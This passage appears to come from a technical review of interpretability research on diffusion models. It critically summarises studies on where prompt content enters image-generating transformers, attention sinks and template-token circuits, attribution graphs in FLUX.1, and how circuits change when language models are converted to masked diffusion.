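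Weights are also harder to interpret in diffusion transformers. A head in a double-stream block has separate query, key, value and output matrices for text and image, so it has four QK products and four OV products, one for each pairing of the two streams. Elhage and colleagues could turn such products into tables because their models had a fixed list of token embeddings. A diffusion transformer has no such list, because its text input consists of vectors that another network has already adapted to the whole prompt, and its image tokens start as noise.

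Finally, every component runs once per denoising step. A four-step run of FLUX.1 applies each of its 57 blocks four times, and a late block at one step can affect an early block at the next.

### Finding where the prompt's content enters

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for the blocks that bring a named person, character, place, animal, style or type of unsafe content into a picture. They measured how much text token $j$ contributes to image token $i$ in each block:

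$$\text{cont}_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_j \Big\rVert$$

This measure accounts for the length of the vectors the heads produce as well as the attention weights. In a block with one head, a word that gets 60% of the attention but produces a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a word that gets 10% of the attention and produces a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2.

The researchers averaged this measure over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, and ranked the blocks. To test the ranking, they gave the top blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", and the other blocks the original, "the Batman walking through a desert". In FLUX, where the text tokens have their own residual stream, they ran both prompts and patched the text stream entering the chosen blocks. They then used a vision–language model to check whether Batman was still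 in the picture, and a separate measure to compare artistic styles.

The results varied between models and subjects. The important blocks were concentrated in a narrow range in SANA but were more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, characters, places and celebrities disappeared more readily than animals as more blocks were changed. Changing the prompt in four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists, but removing Van Gogh's took about 12 blocks.

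The ranking is fast, but it doesn't always find the best blocks. Zarei and colleagues also tested every run of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered the style score by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six blocks their method chose. Some set of six non-consecutive blocks might do better than either.

"Knowledge" also overstates what the test locates. Withholding Batman's name from a block shows whether the model uses the name there. The information about Batman's appearance could be in that block's attention weights, in later MLP layers or partly in the text encoder. The researchers then fine-tuned only the selected blocks. Changing five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed an artist's style about as well as changing the whole model, with roughly 30% less memory. This is useful, but Hase and colleagues' results on factual edits are a reason not to treat it as confirmation that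 those blocks store the style.

### Choices the prompt leaves open

Comparing a prompt with a neutral one can't show where a model makes a choice that the original prompt never mentioned. For example, an image generator given "a photo of a person" must still choose an age and a gender. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated images from such prompts, labelled the images with a classifier, and trained linear classifiers to predict the label from each layer's activity. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net model, the predictions were more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers.

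The researchers then steered the activity along the directions the classifiers had found, choosing a direction at random for each batch of images to even out the results. They measured the distance between the mix of people in the images and a target mix. With two genders and an even target, a 90–10 split gives a distance of 0.57, close to the original model's 0.564. Steering after self-attention reduced this to 0.085, and steering after cross-attention reduced it to 0.365. Steering after self-attention also worked better for age and race.

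This is good evidence that self-attention is the better place to steer in that model, but the case that self-attention makes the decision is weaker. When Zaleska and colleagues fine-tuned layers instead of steering them, self-attention did better for gender but worse for age and race. They also trained classifiers to tell whether an image of a man came from a general prompt or from "a photo of a man", and took the classifiers' success as a sign of two different mechanisms. But the classifiers could have succeeded just by detecting traces of the word "man".

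SANA was the only diffusion transformer in the study. Steering six of its 20 self-attention layers changed a person's apparent gender while altering the background less than steering all 20 did, but the evidence is a set of example images. SANA also keeps self-attention and cross-attention in separate layers. A model with joint attention divides the same attention between text and image tokens, so one would have to compare parts of a single attention matrix.

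### What attention maps show

Researchers have mostly used attention in diffusion transformers to find which part of a picture corresponds to a word. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral et al., 2025) adds words such as "cat" and "sky" to FLUX as extra tokens. These tokens attend to the image and to each other, but the image and prompt tokens can't attend to them, so the picture doesn't change. It then takes the dot product of each word's attention output with that of each image patch.

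On a standard set of photographs with the main object outlined, the resulting maps had an average overlap score of 71.0, compared with 59.9 for raw attention weights. (The score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, as a percentage of the total area they cover.) On pictures with several kinds of object, the maps scored 51.4 and the raw weights 27.0. The output of attention is therefore a better guide to an object's location than the attention weights are. The maps resemble a lens with a vocabulary that the user chooses, and like a lens, they don't show which information the model uses.

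*Seg4Diff* found that a few blocks in Stable Diffusion 3, especially the ninth, matched words to coherent regions of the image. Blurring the image tokens' attention to text in such blocks produced pictures that no longer fitted the prompt, while blurring it in other blocks had little effect. This comes closer to showing that the model uses these matches, although the published comparison relies on example images.

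High attention can also have little to do with a word's content. Language models often put a lot of attention on a few tokens called attention sinks, such as the first token of a text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, found that the diffusion models they tested have sinks near the boundary between text and image tokens and at the corners of the image.

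### A circuit through template tokens

The most detailed account of heads in an image generator describes the attention sinks in Qwen-Image, an open model with 60 blocks of 24 heads each. The model gets its text vectors from a vision–language model designed for chat, so the system wraps each prompt in a chat template. Five template tokens remain after the prompt when the image model receives it. These tokens are the same for every prompt and mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's.

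*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how image tokens divide their attention between these five tokens and the prompt.

| Prompts | Average prompt length in tokens | Template's share of image-to-text attention | Attention per template token relative to a prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An apple" | 2 | About 92% | 4.6 times |
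| Short English prompts | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| Long Chinese prompts | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times |
| Long English prompts | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times |

Image tokens still attend mostly to other image tokens. On the short English prompts, the template received 19% of the image tokens' total attention and the prompt received 4.6%. Template tokens were also the main attention sinks in two other models, FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo.

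The template tokens contain almost no information about the prompt when they enter the image model. When Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, the median similarity between the new and original images was 0.99. A few images changed drastically, but stronger guidance towards the prompt mostly corrected them.

Next, the researchers cut off the template tokens' attention to other tokens in a version of the model that generates an image in one step. Cutting off their attention to the prompt hardly changed a generated apple. Cutting off their attention to the image tokens in the first block alone also had little effect, but doing so in the first two blocks made the apple disappear. The researchers concluded that the prompt's content enters the image tokens in the first block, and that the template tokens pick it up from the image tokens in the second. Image tokens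 in later blocks can then get the object's identity from the template tokens without going back to the prompt.

They also ran the model on "An apple" and "A banana" and copied the queries, keys and values of individual heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attend most to the prompt, the copying failed to produce a banana and pushed the image towards a portrait of a person, the model's default for an empty prompt. When they started with the heads that attend least to the prompt, copying about 18% of the 1,440 heads was enough to produce a banana. Of the roughly 270 heads that attend least to the prompt, 89 were in the first ten blocks and 85 in the last ten. Copying only the early heads changed the fruit cleanly, copying only the late heads changed it with some distortion, and copying only the 96 heads in between changed almost nothing.

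This second experiment is weaker evidence for the circuit than it looks. A head that ignores the prompt may attend to the template, but it may also attend only to the image. Copying the head's queries, keys and values includes those of the image tokens, so the banana could come from the image tokens. In a further test that supports this objection, Li and colleagues copied only the template tokens' queries, keys and values. The picture changed drastically after a fraction of the blocks, but a banana never appeared. Copying only those of the prompt tokens didn't produce one either. The researchers accept that the image tokens in particular carry part of the object's identity.

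The image depends on the template tokens being in a normal state. The experiments don't show that these tokens store "apple", because disrupting tokens that receive so much attention could ruin an image whatever they contain. It is also unclear why the model uses them. They sit between the prompt and the image, where other diffusion models also have attention sinks, but position can't be the whole reason, because many of the strongest sinks in FLUX.2 come before the prompt, in the template's opening instructions.

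### Removing the prompt-reading heads

If the heads that attend most to the prompt do little, the model should work without them. Li and colleagues removed the top 360 heads, a quarter of the total, during the last 80% of the denoising steps. This saves $0.8 \times 360/1440 = 20\%$ of the operations in joint attention. The model's score on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects, numbers and colours appear, fell by 1.4 points, from 76.1 to 74.7. Image quality declined more, with a score that predicts human preferences falling from 9.56 to 8.76.

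Removing the 288 heads that attend most to the prompt gave a GenEval score of 75.5, compared with 69.6 for the 288 that attend most to the template and 51.3 for a random 288. Removing the random set probably did so much damage because it included heads that connect image tokens to each other. Removing even a small fraction of those heads breaks the picture into unrelated patches.

The pruning shows that the model can do without the prompt-reading heads after the first fifth of the steps, when it may no longer need the prompt. The researchers did not prune the heads during the first fifth because the model settles the object's identity then. Their description of these heads as "causally inert" therefore goes further than the result supports.

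### Tracing features with DifFRACT

Evidence that the prompt matters mainly in the early steps comes from *DifFRACT*, which adapts transcoders and attribution graphs to FLUX.1. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov used a fast version of the model that takes four steps. They trained a separate transcoder for the text and image MLP layers in each of the first 16 blocks. Because the same MLP layer receives different kinds of input at different steps, each transcoder first adjusts its input $x$ to the step:

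$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t, \qquad z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde{x} + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The entries of $z$ are the features' activities. Without this adjustment, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

A graph in a language model ends at a logit. Here it ends at one chosen feature, such as "cat eyes", at one position and one denoising step. As in Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement model, the target's value before its threshold is a sum of contributions. For an earlier feature with activity $z_i$ that writes along direction $d_i$, the contribution is

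$$A_i = z_i\,(q \odot g_t)^\top d_i$$

where $q$ is the direction that influences the target, traced back to the earlier block, and $g_t$ is that block's gate. Suppose the feature has an activity of 2, $q^\top d_i$ is 0.6, and the gate is the same for every entry. The contribution is 0.6 when the gate is 0.5, but only 0.12 when the gate is 0.1. Even with everything else equal, an edge can therefore be important at one step and negligible at another.

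The method builds the graph backwards from the target, expanding the most influential features first and using up to 1,000 backward passes. This takes about 40 minutes on an H100. An image feature's graph has around 10,000 nodes because the same feature can be active on many patches. Adding up each feature's contributions over all positions leaves about 1,000 nodes, and pruning removes more than half of those. Contributions from different patches can cancel out in the sum, which hides them.

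#### From prompt to image

The researchers built graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps. On average, the text stream's share of influence fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Part of the drop is unavoidable because the image tokens hold only noise at first, but an intervention also supported it. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. In the slower version of FLUX.1, the text share fell similarly, from 77.9% to 6.1%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it fell only from 91.5% to 36.1%, so prompt-reading heads might be harder to remove there.

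#### Blind tests of the graphs

For ten interventions, annotators compared an original image with an altered one and chose from a fixed list of answers without knowing what the researchers had changed. One experiment used prompts such as "a baseball bat on a table". The graph contained features for the bat and features for related words such as "glove" and "batter". Suppressing the related features left an object of the right shape that no longer looked like a baseball bat in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% when the bat features were suppressed. Suppressing the bat features replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images, compared with 6.3% for the related features. A search for features active on the word "bat" would have missed the related ones.

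Another graph contained a text feature for "dog" that suppresses cat features. Reversing this feature never turned a dog into a cat, and suppressing the dog features did so in 1 of 36 images (2.8%). Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images. The combined test suppressed the dog features less strongly than the separate test did, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the cat-suppressing feature.

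The most careful comparison used objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which FLUX.1 often draws in red. The researchers suppressed a "red" image feature together with three text features, and compared different methods of choosing the text features. One annotator judged 240 images for each method.

| Choice of the three text features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
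| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None, red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Picked from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's features destroyed fewer objects than co-activation did and produced the right colour more often, though the difference in colour was not statistically significant. Of the 33 objects that the graph's features destroyed, 30 came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry. On two other models, with a vision–language model as the judge, the graph's features did better than co-activation on both measures.

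These tests show that graphs can help find useful interventions that simpler searches miss. The tests are less informative about normal computation, because the interventions multiplied features by as much as −80, far outside their usual range. The researchers also chose their case studies after inspecting about 2,000 features and 150 graphs.

#### The blocks left out

The graphs cover 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks. The other three double-stream blocks and all 38 later blocks run normally during the interventions, but the graphs don't explain what they compute. A graph can explain part of how the model builds an internal "red" feature, but not how that feature makes a stop sign red. After pruning, features account for only 46% of the value of an image target. Errors account for 30%, and most of the rest comes from the input or from discarded connections. For text targets, features account for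 84%. As in language models, the graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain how the model computes them.

### Circuits before and after conversion to masked diffusion

Diffusion also works on text. A masked diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides of each blank. It still predicts words from a vocabulary, so logit-based methods apply with few changes. Developers often make such a model by retraining an ordinary language model, which lets researchers compare circuits before and after the retraining.

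In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B on four tasks. A model can solve two of them, choosing the right name and giving a later year, from the preceding text. The other two depend more on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 6 and 8. In infilling, it supplies a phrase missing from the middle of a sentence.

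For each task, the researchers took 500 examples that both models in a pair got right and used EAP-IG to find the 1,000 highest-scoring edges. In the diffusion models, they kept the same blanks in the original and counterfactual prompts, changed only the visible words, and averaged the scores over the denoising steps. They measured depth as the average layer number, weighted by the scores of the components in each layer. The table gives their overlap scores as approximate numbers of shared edges.

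| Task | Original model | Shared edges out of 1,000 | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | Qwen | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Right name | LLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
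| Infilling | LLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of the old circuit when the preceding text is enough for the task, and moves computation to earlier layers when the model needs the whole sequence. The depth figures support this conclusion better than the counts of shared edges. For example, Qwen's infilling circuit kept more edges than its name circuit. The size of the infilling shift is uncertain, since the average layer after conversion was about 10.6 in a separate test with two or four denoising steps.

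Ablations suggest that the edges and layers matter. Removing the shared edges lowered accuracy on the name task to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other edges left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, zeroing selected components in layers 2 to 8 lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while control ablations left it at 89.4%. The 91.2% baseline is far above either diffusion model's accuracy on the full task (47.7% and 32.2%), so it must come from a different set of examples.

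The logit lens worked without modification because each diffusion model shares a vocabulary with the model it was converted from. It showed that components in the diffusion models favoured single tokens less strongly than those in the original models. More than 70% of the selected components stayed the same from one denoising step to the next, and most of the variation was in the edges between them. These results don't isolate the effect of diffusion, because the converted models also trained on additional data. A fairer control would be a copy of the original model trained on the same data without the change to diffusion.

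### Which methods have carried over

Masked diffusion language models need only small adjustments. Image generators need more, and how much depends on whether the method requires an output token.

| Method | In diffusion transformers for images |
|---|---|
| Linear classifiers on activations | Work unchanged |
| Ablation and activation patching | Work with matched starting noise and an image-level measure |
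| Transcoders and attribution graphs | Redesigned to account for the denoising step, with a feature as the target |
| Logit lens | No direct counterpart, though concept maps partly replace it |
| Token tables from QK and OV weights | No counterpart |
| Automated search for a whole circuit | No established counterpart |
| Faithfulness of a whole circuit | No established counterpart |

The last two gaps are the most serious. The template-token account describes how information travels but doesn't list the heads and MLP layers that suffice to draw an apple, and nobody seems to have tested such a list by ablating everything else. ACDC could in principle work with any measure of the image, but testing each edge would require generating new images. Gradient methods such as EAP would need less compute, but they would require a differentiable score for "contains an apple" and a gradient that passes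 through every denoising step. One-step generators are a sensible place to start because the gradient would pass through only one step.
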